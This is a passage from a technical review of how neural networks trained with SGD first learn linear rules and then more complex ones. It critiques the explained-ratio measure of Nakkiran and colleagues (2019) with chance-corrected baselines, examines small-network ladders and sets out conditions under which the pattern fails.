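Nakkiran and colleagues write that the null ratio can be shown to be small. It is small at 58% accuracy, but on MNIST the null model accounts for more than half of the network's information. Because the null ratio rises with accuracy, raw ratios of 0.79 on MNIST and 0.80 on the animal task are not equally good evidence.

The difference is easier to see in the errors that L shares with the network. With equal accuracies and symmetric errors, a ratio of 0.80 on the animal task means that L makes about 70% of the network's errors, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. On MNIST, a ratio of 0.79 means that L makes only about half of the network's errors, compared with 13% under independence.

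A simple correction, proposed here and not in the 2019 paper, rescales the ratio so that the null model scores 0 and a full explanation still scores 1:

corrected ratio = (ratio − null ratio) / (1 − null ratio).

| Task | Raw ratio | Corrected, reported null | Corrected, calculated null |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Animals against objects | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| First five against last five | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
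| Sinusoid | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

MNIST ranks near the top of the four tasks in the raw figures but last against the chance baseline, whichever null ratio one uses. The alphabetical task's result hardly changes, since chance explains almost nothing there. It therefore gives some of the best evidence, even though its linear classifier is the poorest.

On the alphabetical task, Nakkiran and colleagues fitted L to the network's own labels at T0, an advantage the null model didn't have. The low accuracy also makes the ratio noisier, with a standard error of roughly 0.04 for a single run. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between 0.74 and 0.02, but they make the difference between 0.73 and 0.71 hard to interpret.

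The correction magnifies errors when the null ratio is high, so an error of 0.01 in the raw MNIST ratio becomes 0.02. It has the same form as the chance correction in error consistency, κ, and Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ still depends on the classifiers' accuracies after correction. The corrected ratio also doesn't measure the share of answers that the network copies from L. Suppose the network and L are both 75% accurate, and the network copies L on a random 60% of photographs, with independent errors on the rest. The raw ratio is then 0.80 and the corrected ratio is 0.74, both higher than the copied share of 0.60.

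### Does the linear classifier explain "almost all" of the early performance?

According to the abstract of the 2019 paper, a linear classifier can explain almost all of the performance improvement in the initial epochs, but the reported ratios leave 20% to 26% unexplained at T0.

One defence is that T0 is the least favourable step in the first phase, because the network is about to overtake every linear classifier and any nonlinear learning is most likely to show there. A noisy copy of L can have a ratio of 1 before T0, but at T0 the ratio can be 1 only if the two classifiers' labels are identical or exactly opposite, which is unlikely when they are trained separately.

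The claim is about the whole improvement up to T0, which is what the ratio at T0 measures. The network starts with essentially no information about the labels, so I(F;Y) at T0 is the total gain of the first phase, and the explained ratio is the share of that gain that L accounts for. A higher ratio at an earlier step would support "almost all" only for a shorter phase, and Nakkiran and colleagues publish no ratios for earlier steps.

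Theodosis's lecture notes go further, attributing all of the network's performance to the linear classifier until the two curves separate very near the best linear accuracy. Whether this is compatible with a ratio of 0.80 depends on whether "near" is measured in accuracy or in information. On the animal task, μ is 0.151 bits at T0. If μ never fell before then, L cannot have explained all of the network's performance once that performance exceeded 0.151 bits, which corresponds to 72.5% accuracy. The curves must therefore separate at or before 72.5%, while the best linear accuracy is 75%. A gap of 2.5 points is small in accuracy, but it accounts for a fifth of the information at 75%.

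The linear classifier explains most of the network's performance, and Nakkiran and colleagues also use the word "most" when they discuss the plots. This remains true on all four tasks after correcting for chance, though only narrowly on MNIST. "Almost all" would overstate how much the classifier explains at T0.

### A stronger baseline

The comparison with the null model does not establish Nakkiran and colleagues' conclusion that early learning favours linear functions in particular, and not just any function that does better than chance. It rules out a classifier whose errors have nothing to do with the images, but real classifiers, linear or not, rarely make errors like that, because some photographs are harder to classify than others.

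Suppose half the photographs are so easy that any trained classifier gets them right, and two classifiers guess independently on the other half. Each is 75% accurate. They share only whatever makes the easy photographs easy, yet the four-count formula gives them an explained ratio of 0.61, far above the null model's 0.24. So a network could have an explained ratio well above the null model's without having learned anything specifically linear.

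Measurements on real classifiers suggest that shared difficulty is common. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Their average accuracy was 75.6%. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. The same researchers trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with varied settings and again found much more similarity than chance would produce.

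The ImageNet average can be converted into an explained ratio. If two classifiers on a balanced binary task were each 75.6% accurate and both right or both wrong on 85% of examples, the ratio would be 0.80, the same as for the linear classifier on the animal task. The comparison is loose, because ImageNet has many classes and the 66 models differ in accuracy. Still, most of the models are deep networks, so a ratio of 0.80 isn't by itself evidence of a linear rule.

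Independent errors are an unrealistic baseline for language models too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that separate models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If image classifiers behave similarly, the null model underestimates ordinary overlap most on tasks like MNIST, where its ratio is already high.

A better comparison would use a nonlinear classifier G, trained on the same images as L and equally informative about the labels. If L explained the network at T0 much better than G did, this would support a specifically linear phase. If the two did equally well, the ratios might be high mainly because some images are easy to classify. Nakkiran and colleagues do not report this comparison for their linear classifiers.

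Another neural network would be a poor choice for G. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found that networks learn the examples in real datasets in much the same order, even when their architectures differ. A second network whose training was stopped at the same accuracy would therefore probably explain the first very well, even if neither was close to linear.

Hacohen and colleagues also tested AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers in a weighted vote. Their weak classifiers were linear, but the combined decision boundary can be nonlinear. The order in which AdaBoost learned the examples correlated only weakly with the networks' order. This weak correlation makes AdaBoost a promising candidate for G, and it suggests that the overlap between networks is not due only to some images being easy for every method. It doesn't show how AdaBoost would compare with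 L at T0, because it describes the order of learning rather than the set of errors at one accuracy.

To match G's accuracy to L's, the experimenter can limit G's size or give it fewer training images. Flipping some of G's labels at random would also lower its accuracy, but the added errors would be unrelated to the images, making G more like the null model. On the alphabetical task, G should train on the network's labels at T0, as L did, so that both have the same advantage. It also helps to compute how much of G's performance L explains, because a flexible classifier can end up with a nearly linear rule on the data. In that case, a high ratio for G would not count against the linear account.

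## Replacing the linear classifier with small convolutional networks

A linear classifier can explain only a small part of what a good network eventually learns. When the task is to distinguish the first five CIFAR-10 classes, in alphabetical order, from the last five, the best linear classifier can account for at most about 4% of the performance of a network with 90% accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that SGD learns the rest in the same way, by moving through increasingly complex models.

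### The conjecture

Write g1, g2, … for the simple models, in order of complexity, and G_i for the label that g_i predicts. The conjecture is that there are training steps T_1 < T_2 < … such that

μ(F_t;G_i) ≈ I(F_t;Y) for t ≤ T_i, and

μ(F_t;G_i) ≈ I(G_i;Y) for t > T_i,

where μ(F_t;G_i) is the performance correlation with G_i in place of L. If g1 is linear, these are the two original claims, with T_1 as T0. The new part is that the same thing happens at every higher rung. Each model explains everything the network has learned up to the step where their performance matches, and the network keeps that part afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues expect some overlap in practice, with the network learning parts of different complexity at the same time.

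In a footnote they add that the models below each g_i should also explain it. This follows from the conjecture. At T_2 the network and g2 perform equally well, so if g2 explains nearly all of the network's performance, the two give nearly the same labels. The network has also kept what it learned from g1, so g2 must contain it too. g1 explains g2 only in a limited sense, since it can account for no more of g2's performance than g1 itself achieves.

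This nesting lets the experimenter measure μ against one model at a time. Without it, the experimenter would have to treat all the models up to g_i as one combined classifier, and three binary models together with F and Y would give 32 cells to count instead of eight. Nakkiran and colleagues do not report how well their simple models explain one another, although the stored labels are enough to check this.

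The conjecture has little content without a specific measure of complexity. If g_i were the network itself, frozen at step T_i, any network that kept its correct answers and steadily added new ones would nearly satisfy both conditions, however complicated its first answers were. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. A reviewer of their paper also thought the idea of increasing complexity was "not very much formalized".

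### The experiment

For their test, Nakkiran and colleagues measured complexity by the number of convolutional layers. They trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet), in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, on the alphabetical task, and it reached more than 90% accuracy. They chose this task because linear classifiers do poorly on it and because various architectures performed about as well on it as on the full ten-class problem. They suggest that both tasks require telling similar classes apart, such as cats and dogs.

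The simple models were convolutional networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, corresponding to the shallowest layers of the ResNet. Each was trained on the labels that the fully trained ResNet gave to the training images. All the networks used SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones, whereas the main experiment used plain SGD. The curves cover 20,000 steps, about 51 epochs.

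The table gives the explained ratio for each small network at the step where the ResNet reaches that network's performance, next to the ratio for a null model with the same accuracy but random errors. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas from the comparison with chance, assuming balanced labels and symmetric errors.

| Simple model | Explained ratio | Null ratio | Corrected ratio | Accuracy implied by the null ratio |
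|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 73% |
| 4 layers | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 78% |
| 6 layers | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 82% |

All three small networks explain far more than would be expected by chance. The deeper ones have slightly higher raw ratios, but the null ratio rises faster with depth, and the 6-layer network has the lowest corrected ratio. The linear classifier had a higher corrected ratio on the same task, 0.73, but the results aren't directly comparable because that one involved a smaller network and an L fitted to that network at T0.

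On retention, Nakkiran and colleagues write that I(G_i;Y) remains flat while the ResNet overfits. This quantity must be constant because g_i no longer changes, so they presumably mean μ(F_t;G_i), which they describe as levelling off for one small network after another. The ResNet's accuracy alone explains part of this plateau. By calculation, a 90% accurate network whose errors were unrelated to those of the small networks would have a μ of about 62% of I(G_i;Y) for each of them.

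### Why the larger networks separate less clearly

Nakkiran and colleagues found that the phases were less distinct for the 4- and 6-layer networks than for the 2-layer network or the linear classifier, and suggested two reasons.

One problem is that imitation may not find the small network that explains the ResNet best. Logistic loss gives a linear classifier essentially one target, which SGD approaches from any starting point. A convolutional network has many good settings of its weights, and SGD may end at any of them. They point out that even a model with the same architecture as the ResNet would not recover it exactly by training on its outputs. The ratio could therefore fall below 1 even if the conjecture were true. This also makes the conjecture hard to refute, since one can blame any low ratio on a failed search. Training several small networks from different starting weights would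 at least show how much the ratio depends on the search.

The other reason is that depth may be the wrong scale. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) develop a theory that counts a function as simple if a network can express it with few hidden units (neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads). On that scale, a shallow network with many filters may be more complex than a deep one with few. An experimenter could test this by varying the number of filters in the small networks while keeping their depth fixed. The theory describes training as a series of long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss, with the network becoming more complex at each drop. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved that such stepwise learning occurs in linear networks and in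 two-layer networks on particular data, but proving it for whole training runs, especially of deeper networks, remains an open problem.

A third reason is that the null ratio rises as the small networks become more accurate, which leaves less room between chance and a full explanation. The unexplained part also grows in bits, even when the ratio stays the same. The next table gives estimates of these amounts, based on the implied accuracies.

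| Simple model | I(G_i;Y) | Explained at the matching step | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.159 | 0.108 | 0.051 |
| 4 layers | 0.240 | 0.173 | 0.067 |
| 6 layers | 0.320 | 0.230 | 0.090 |

The rungs are only about 0.08 bits apart, and the 6-layer network leaves more than that unexplained. By the time the ResNet matches the 6-layer network, the 4-layer network should have plateaued at 0.240 bits. The 6-layer network explains 0.230 bits at that step, so it seems to explain no more than the 4-layer network should. These estimates are rough, because the same formula failed to reproduce two of the null ratios in the linear experiment. Still, they suggest that the evidence for a separate 6-layer phase is weak.

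The null model is also a poor baseline here because, as Hacohen and colleagues found, networks of different architectures learn examples in much the same order. A more demanding test would compare the fully trained 2-layer network with a 6-layer network stopped early at the same 73% accuracy. If the 6-layer network explained the ResNet just as well, the 2-layer network's explanatory power would not be due to its having only two layers.

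### Imitating the final network

The small convolutional networks learned from the labels the ResNet gave at the end of training, rather than at T0 as L did on this task. By then most of those labels were correct, so learning from them was close to ordinary training.

This probably makes μ too low in the early part of the curves. Several 2-layer networks may be 73% accurate but make different mistakes, and labels from the end of training contain very little information about which one the ResNet resembled when it reached that accuracy. If the fit produces a different one, μ will be too low, as with the tied linear classifiers in the square example. Late in training, μ is biased upward because the fit favours small networks that resemble the finished ResNet. This upward bias should be slight when nearly all the labels are true.

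Fitting the small networks to the final ResNet does prevent them from scoring well at the matching step just by copying the ResNet's early labels, since they are never trained on those labels. Copying is a bigger concern here than for a linear classifier because a 6-layer network can reproduce a much wider range of rules. It would be best to fit each small network twice, once to the ResNet's labels at the matching step and once to its final labels, and to report both ratios.

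### Ladders built from data

Other researchers have used a series of datasets instead of a series of models, which avoids having to rank models by complexity. Refinetti and colleagues, for example, made artificial versions of CIFAR-10, called clones, that share different amounts of statistical information with the real images. The more statistics a clone shares with the real images, the longer a network trained on it keeps up with one trained on the real images. They saw the same ordering in a vision transformer, which has no convolutions, and in a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet.

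Only the simplest distributions in this sequence are exact. A distribution can match the averages and pairwise variation of the images and have no further structure, but any distribution that goes beyond these has non-zero statistics of infinitely many higher orders. Refinetti and colleagues therefore had to use image generators for the more complex distributions. Their test also compares accuracies rather than predictions, so the reviewer's objection from 2019 applies. Computing μ between the two networks would show whether they correctly classify the same images.

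In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made a series of increasingly complex clones of a collection of children's stories. The clones contain only interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens (words or pieces of words). An interaction among three tokens is a pattern that does not show up in any two of them alone. They trained a four-layer transformer on the real stories to fill in missing words and measured its loss on each clone during training. The loss stopped improving after about 10,000 steps on the 3-token clone and about 30,000 on the 9-token clone, but was still falling at 100,000 on the 33-token clone. A small GPT-style model trained to predict the next word also learned interactions among fewer tokens first. The main weakness is that they produced the clones by repeatedly replacing words in real sentences,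 so traces of the original text may remain, as they concede.

The same ordering appears in image generation. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a network to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real images and on random ones with the same averages and pairwise variation. They also prove, for a simplified model, that the number of training samples needed to learn pairwise statistics grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, while the number needed for certain fourth-order statistics grows at least as fast as the cube of the dimensions. This gap can disappear when the two kinds of statistics are related, because learning the pairwise statistics then helps the model learn the fourth-order ones.

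### Are the lower rungs retained?

Work on language models seems at first to contradict the second half of the conjecture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared word probabilities from more than 1,400 model checkpoints with n-gram probabilities, which depend only on how often a word follows the previous n − 1 words in the training data. During training, the correlation peaked first for single-word frequency, then for pairs, and so on up to sequences of five. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

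A model that makes good use of context will correlate less with plain word frequency even if it still has all the information that frequency provides. A fall of this kind therefore does not necessarily mean forgetting, and the same is true of a fall in the explained ratio. Testing for forgetting would require measuring how much frequency adds to the model's own prediction, just as I(L;Y|F) measures what the linear classifier adds in the binary case.

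*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes a clearer loss of ability from earlier work, in which networks learned to do well on artificial data that matched only the low-order statistics of the training set, then got worse at it later in training. Because this was measured on artificial data, μ on real images could stay flat throughout. The paper's own experiments remove the low-order differences between classes before training. In some cases this backfired because the removal added information about the classes to the higher-order statistics, and after many epochs the network reached a lower loss than on the original data. At least in those cases, a network could learn from complex statistics without first learning the simple ones.

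### Where the order comes from

The conjecture lacks a general measure of complexity, and none of these ladders provides one. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that doesn't depend on architecture, the length of a rule's shortest description. In their theory, a network adopts a more complex rule only when the rule shortens the description of the data by more than the added length of describing the rule. However, their ladder describes how the rules change as the amount of training data grows, not as the number of training steps grows, so it does not directly predict T_1, T_2 and so on.

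The order may also depend on the training method. In simplified linear models, ordinary gradient descent learns one direction in the data, or one attention head, at a time. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, another optimiser, doesn't learn step by step in either case.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first. Networks would then learn simple patterns early only because those patterns are common in nature or in the data people collect. If so, a network trained on a dataset where a complex pattern is more common than a simple one could learn the complex pattern first.

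## Conditions under which the pattern weakens or fails

μ can be computed for any two classifiers and a set of true labels, and its identities and upper bounds hold regardless of how the network got its weights. But whether μ tracks I(F_t;Y) until T0 and then levels off near I(L;Y) is an empirical question, and the answer could depend on the starting weights, the optimiser or the data. Under some conditions the pattern holds for trivial reasons, and under others μ misses an entire stage of learning.

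### What the 2019 experiments varied

| Condition | Evidence from Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Task | μ curves for four binary tasks |
| Starting weights | 10 random draws per experiment, all by Xavier initialisation |
| Architecture | μ curves for a convolutional network, a perceptron and a ResNet; others mentioned only in words |
| Optimiser | plain SGD for the linear comparison, SGD with momentum for the ResNet |
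| Dropout and weight decay | "preliminary experiments", no figures |
| More than two classes | "preliminary results", no figures |

The ResNet experiment changed the optimiser, the architecture and the simple models at once, so no comparison isolates the effect of the optimiser. A reviewer asked for μ curves in cases where the pattern should break, to learn "what exactly is necessary for the conjectured behavior to happen". The paper includes one deliberately bad initialisation, but no μ curve for it.

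Later papers often cite the 2019 finding but rarely compute μ, so there is little direct replication. In *Do Neural Networks Generalize from Self-Averaging Sub-classifiers*, Sun and Chatain (2023) propose replacing the linear classifier in the measure with AdaBoost, adding weak classifiers to get a series of increasingly complex models. They refer to experimental evidence in the abstract, but the body is a research plan, and its only μ curves are copies of the 2019 ones. Their criterion, that the network adds nothing beyond a boosted classifier from the next phase, is also lenient, because any sufficiently accurate classifier would meet it.

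Sun and Chatain also identify the learning rate as a possible limit. They cite a 2019 experiment by Li, Wei and Ma, who added an easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained with a small learning rate picked up the patch from the start, which suggests that small learning rates favour memorising complex patterns early. Nakkiran and colleagues used small learning rates and still found high explained ratios, so the effect may depend on the data containing something as easy to memorise as the patch. Nobody seems to have tested this by plotting μ at several learning rates.

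### Bad starting weights

Nakkiran and colleagues compared a good and a bad starting point for SGD. They drew points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, labelled them with a straight line and made 10% of the labels wrong. They produced the good start by training a three-layer network for 100 ordinary SGD steps, and the bad start by fitting the same network to the training points together with extra, randomly labelled points. Both starts had 88% accuracy on the training set. Further SGD from the bad start fitted the training set more closely but did not improve accuracy on new data.

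If L is the straight line itself, nothing else about a new point helps to predict its label once L is known, because the label noise is random. I(F;Y|L) would therefore be zero for every possible network, and the explained ratio would be 1 for both the good and the bad start, as long as the network beats chance. The failure would show only in μ itself, which would stay below I(L;Y) = 0.531 bits. A high ratio on data like these comes from the data and is not evidence of linear learning.

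Bad initializations also have this effect on real images. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each, and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies, then on the original images with their true labels. The table gives test accuracy for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

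| Training method | Ordinary random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With altered copies of images (data augmentation) | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD stayed close to the bad start, moving about 0.21 of the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 from an ordinary start. It made only the small changes needed to fit the true labels, so much of the earlier complexity remained. Each of the other techniques, used alone, brought the network much closer to its usual accuracy.

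Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than most accounts allow. Momentum does not fit that conclusion well, because it repairs nearly all of the damage without adding a penalty for complexity. An ordinary random start is also enough for 84.8% with plain SGD. The experiment does establish that SGD has no general tendency strong enough to reach a simple rule from every starting point. Nakkiran and colleagues anticipate this by restricting their claims to random, or at least "non-pathological", starting weights.

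Liu and colleagues did not compare their networks with a linear classifier, so it is unknown which of the two 2019 claims fails after a bad start. The network might still first learn a roughly linear rule that predicts the true labels and then stall, or it might never learn such a rule. Repeating the experiment on the animal task and measuring μ at each checkpoint would distinguish these cases.

### A case where retention is provable

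Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in an artificial setting, overfitting can leave a simple rule intact. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input x has d coordinates. The first coordinate equals y, but with probability p its sign is flipped. One other coordinate, chosen at random, equals 1, and the rest are 0. That random coordinate is independent of the label, but a classifier can use it to recognise an individual training example and memorise its label.

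The classifier is linear, with weights w, and SGD minimises the average of (1 − y⟨w,x⟩)² over n training examples. The theorem requires n to be small compared with √d, which makes it unlikely that any two training examples share a noise coordinate. It also requires every noise weight to start between −(1 − 2p) and 1 − 2p, with a small margin. The signal weight can start almost anywhere, even at a moderately negative value. Then, with high probability, accuracy on the training set approaches 1 and accuracy on new data approaches 1 − p, the accuracy of the signal coordinate alone.

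Suppose p = 0.1, d is about a million, n = 100 and all weights start at zero. Exactly 10 training examples have the wrong signal. From the formula in the proof, one can calculate where SGD ends up:

- The signal weight converges to 80/101, or 0.79.
- For each of the 90 clean examples, the noise weight only has to supply the missing 0.21.
- For each of the 10 examples with the wrong signal, the noise weight has to overcome the signal, so it grows to 1.79 in size.

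The classifier now fits all 100 examples. But a new example almost certainly has a noise coordinate that never occurred in training. SGD has not changed that coordinate's weight, since each step changes only the weights of coordinates present in the batch. The signal therefore determines the predicted label, which is correct 90% of the time. If L is the classifier that uses only the signal, the trained classifier gives the same labels as L on nearly all new examples, so μ stays at I(L;Y) = 0.531 bits.

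Without the limit on the noise weights, SGD can erase the initial classifier's accuracy on new data. If the signal weight starts at 2 and each noise weight starts at a random value of +1 or −1, the signal outweighs the noise and the classifier begins with 90% accuracy on new data. The squared loss penalises scores that are too large as well as too small, so SGD shrinks the signal weight to about 0.8. The untouched noise weights still have size 1 and now determine the predicted label for every new example. Accuracy on new data falls to 50% and μ falls from 0.531 bits to zero, while training accuracy rises from about 90% to 100%. By this calculation, the same data and algorithm can produce complete retention or complete forgetting, depending on the initial weights.

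The theorem's setting differs greatly from image classification. The theorem requires far fewer training examples than the square root of the number of inputs, so for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, it would cover far fewer than 55 examples. Every image also uses the same pixels, so memorising one image can change the predictions for others. The trained model in the theorem is linear, so the theorem does not cover a network that keeps a linear rule while learning a nonlinear one. A NeurIPS reviewer called it a toy example with little relevance to the rest of the paper. It does show how memorisation can be harmless, and it gives a condition for this that researchers could look for in real networks.

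### The accuracy well

Retention can also fail when training starts from random weights, if those weights are small enough. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) report in *The Accuracy Well* that accuracy then rises quickly, drops and recovers only much later. They found this in ReLU networks on MNIST, in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in networks of several purely linear layers. On CIFAR-10, both training and test accuracy follow this pattern, so it is not a form of overfitting.

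The early rise happens while the loss hardly changes. A ten-class network picks the class with the highest score, so even tiny scores give the right answer if the correct class scores highest. Training adds a small component to the scores that favors the correct labels, and this soon outweighs the random component left from initialization.

Accuracy drops because the network learns some parts of the target mapping faster than others. In a two-layer linear network, the target mapping from inputs to classes is a sum of components, each of which distinguishes some classes from others. The strongest component grows fastest and can dominate the scores while they are still tiny. The network then mislabels classes that depend on the weaker components. When the loss begins to fall, the weaker components grow too, and accuracy recovers. Gusev and colleagues do not prove this for ReLU networks, but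 their measurements show that when accuracy is near its lowest, the network predicts fewer different classes and fewer of its hidden neurons contribute.

Smaller starting weights separate the rise, drop and recovery more clearly, and wider networks generally have deeper wells. On MNIST, the well appeared with plain SGD, momentum and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, although the drop was smaller with Adam. Larger starting weights usually gave a steadier rise. A single-layer linear classifier had no well on MNIST, even with small starting weights. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, Gusev and colleagues prove that if such a classifier reaches a final training accuracy of 1 − ε, its accuracy never falls by more than ε during training.

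The paper does not measure μ, but μ cannot exceed I(F_t;Y), so it has to fall when the network's performance collapses. On a balanced binary task with symmetric errors, a drop from 75% to 60% accuracy would limit μ to 0.029 bits. The network's performance might also cross the linear classifier's once as it rises, again as it falls and a third time as it recovers. T0, defined as the first crossing, would then mark the end of a phase that the network later has to repeat. Experimenters who use very small starting weights should report every crossing.

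The well is probably not a problem for the 2019 curves. Xavier initialisation is not especially small, and those networks had a single output unit. In the linear theory, a network with one output has only one component to learn, so there are no weaker components for a stronger one to interfere with. The multi-class extension that Nakkiran and colleagues mention would be more likely to have this problem.

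Networks with small starting weights can also depart from the expected order of learning simple features before complex ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that when two-layer networks are trained on data with an XOR-like pattern, their bias towards simple features grows stronger later in training.

### A stage that μ cannot see

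Before a network learns anything about individual inputs, it may learn how common each label is. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early phase in which the network gives nearly the same output for every input. With squared error, the best such output is the average of the training labels. If 90% of the training photographs are labeled "object", the network in this phase gives every photograph a score of about 0.9 for that label.

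Rubruck and colleagues prove that this stage occurs in deep linear networks with bias terms, which are constants added to each layer's weighted sums. A bias acts like an extra input that equals 1 for every example. It strengthens the part of the data that all examples share, and these networks learn the strongest parts first. Rubruck and colleagues also found the stage in convolutional networks trained on a task built from MNIST digits, using Xavier initialisation as in the 2019 experiments, and replicated it on CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces. It can occur without bias terms if the inputs are similar enough.

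A constant label has no entropy, so I(F;Y) and μ are both zero and the explained ratio is undefined. The loss falls during this stage, and accuracy can rise, but μ stays at zero. In one sense the stage fits the first claim perfectly, since a linear classifier with all its weights at zero also gives a constant label, but μ cannot measure this agreement. The omission matters little on balanced binary tasks like those of 2019, because the best constant output is 0.5, which favours neither label.

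When labels are unbalanced, a network in the constant stage can seem to have caught up with L before it has learned anything about the inputs. The table uses invented counts for the earlier case of 100 animals and 900 objects.

| Classifier | Animals found | Objects mislabelled | Accuracy | Information about Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network at the constant stage | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 bits |
| Network soon afterwards | 20 | 0 | 92% | 0.069 bits |
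| L | 80 | 150 | 83% | 0.121 bits |

The network has already overtaken L in accuracy in the top row, but it has not overtaken L in either row when measured by information, which is how Nakkiran and colleagues define T0.

The middle row shows that the explained ratio can be well below 1 even when the network is itself linear. Suppose the network computes the same weighted sum of pixels as L but outputs "animal" only when the sum is very high, because animals are rare. It is then a linear classifier that differs from L only in its constant, and all 20 animals it finds are among the 80 that L finds. Yet μ is 0.036 bits and the explained ratio is only 0.52, because L's "animal" label is much less reliable than the network's. An experimenter could mistake the unexplained half for nonlinear learning. Balancing the classes, as in 2019, makes this mistake less likely. On unbalanced data, one can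 repeat the measurement with several values of L's constant and see whether the unexplained part disappears.

### Evidence for early linearity from other methods

μ has few direct replications, so support for the first claim has to come partly from methods that do not use μ. The strongest such evidence is the proof by Hu and colleagues that a linear model mimics a two-layer network early in training, because it compares the models' outputs directly. Its main limitation is that it assumes inputs built from independent random components, and photographs do not fit that description.

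George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, study the order in which networks learn examples by comparing ordinary training with linearised training, which forces the network to behave like its first-order approximation around the starting weights. The linearised network is linear in its weights but can still be a nonlinear function of the pixels, so it is not a linear classifier in the sense of L. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 both ways from the same starting weights. Because the linearised version learns more slowly, they compared the two at equal average training loss.

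Both versions first learned the easy images, meaning those that networks usually classify correctly even when trained without them. This tendency was stronger in ordinary training. When George and colleagues gave 15% of the training images random labels, the ordinary network also spent more of its training on the correctly labelled images before it began to memorise the others.

This supports the idea that networks generally tend to learn simple things first, and makes it less likely that the tendency is an artefact of one measure. It is weaker support for a linear phase, because a network can overlap with L on images that are easy for both, even if the network follows no linear rule.

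A more direct test comes from number theory. In *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao Sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for Elliptic Curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network to predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a whole number that describes its rational solutions, from data about the curve at each prime up to a limit. They used Adam and dropout, which the 2019 curves for linear classifiers don't cover. For 1,000 elliptic curves in the test set, they approximated the network's score for its predicted rank by a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. In the first three epochs, the median error was at most 2.4% of the gap between the highest and lowest class scores, and the approximate scores always gave the same prediction as the network. The approximation worsened as training continued.

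The timing matches the first claim, but three features of the test weaken it as evidence:

- Bieri and colleagues calculate the weights separately for each curve, from the slope of the network's score at that point. The 2019 claim needs one set of weights for all examples.
- A network of this type with no bias terms would pass the test perfectly at every input, however nonlinear it was, because its score always equals the slope times the input. The error mostly reflects the biases.
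- Relative to the score change that the weighted sum is supposed to account for, the median error was at least about 30% at every epoch, including the first three. The gap between class scores may be large early on simply because some ranks are much rarer than others, as the constant-output stage would predict.

Computing μ with a single linear classifier on the same curves would avoid all three problems, provided the experimenter allowed for the unbalanced ranks.

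In *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the later part of a network linear by replacing every nonlinear function after a chosen layer with the identity, which returns its input unchanged. This reduces the remaining layers to a single matrix, the product of their weight matrices. Lin and colleagues use this matrix to estimate how much each layer relies on combinations of neurons that change how examples are ranked. The replacement is exact if the later layers are already linear and approximate otherwise.

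Applying the same replacement from the input layer onwards turns the whole network into a linear classifier of the raw pixels. Using this classifier's labels as L would remove the need to choose among tied classifiers or fit one to the network's answers. A high explained ratio would show that the network's own weights contain the linear rule. A low ratio would be harder to interpret, because removing the nonlinear functions also changes the relative size of the signals that reach the output. This can distort the labels even when another linear classifier explains the network well.

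## Agreement-based measures and how they relate to performance correlation

To study what networks learn first, most researchers count the test examples that two classifiers both get right, or to which both give the same label, rather than measuring information. These counts are easier to explain than μ and work with any number of classes. On a balanced binary task, they are also closely related to μ, so one can often convert a result from one measure to another.

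### Accuracy on what a shallow model gets right and wrong

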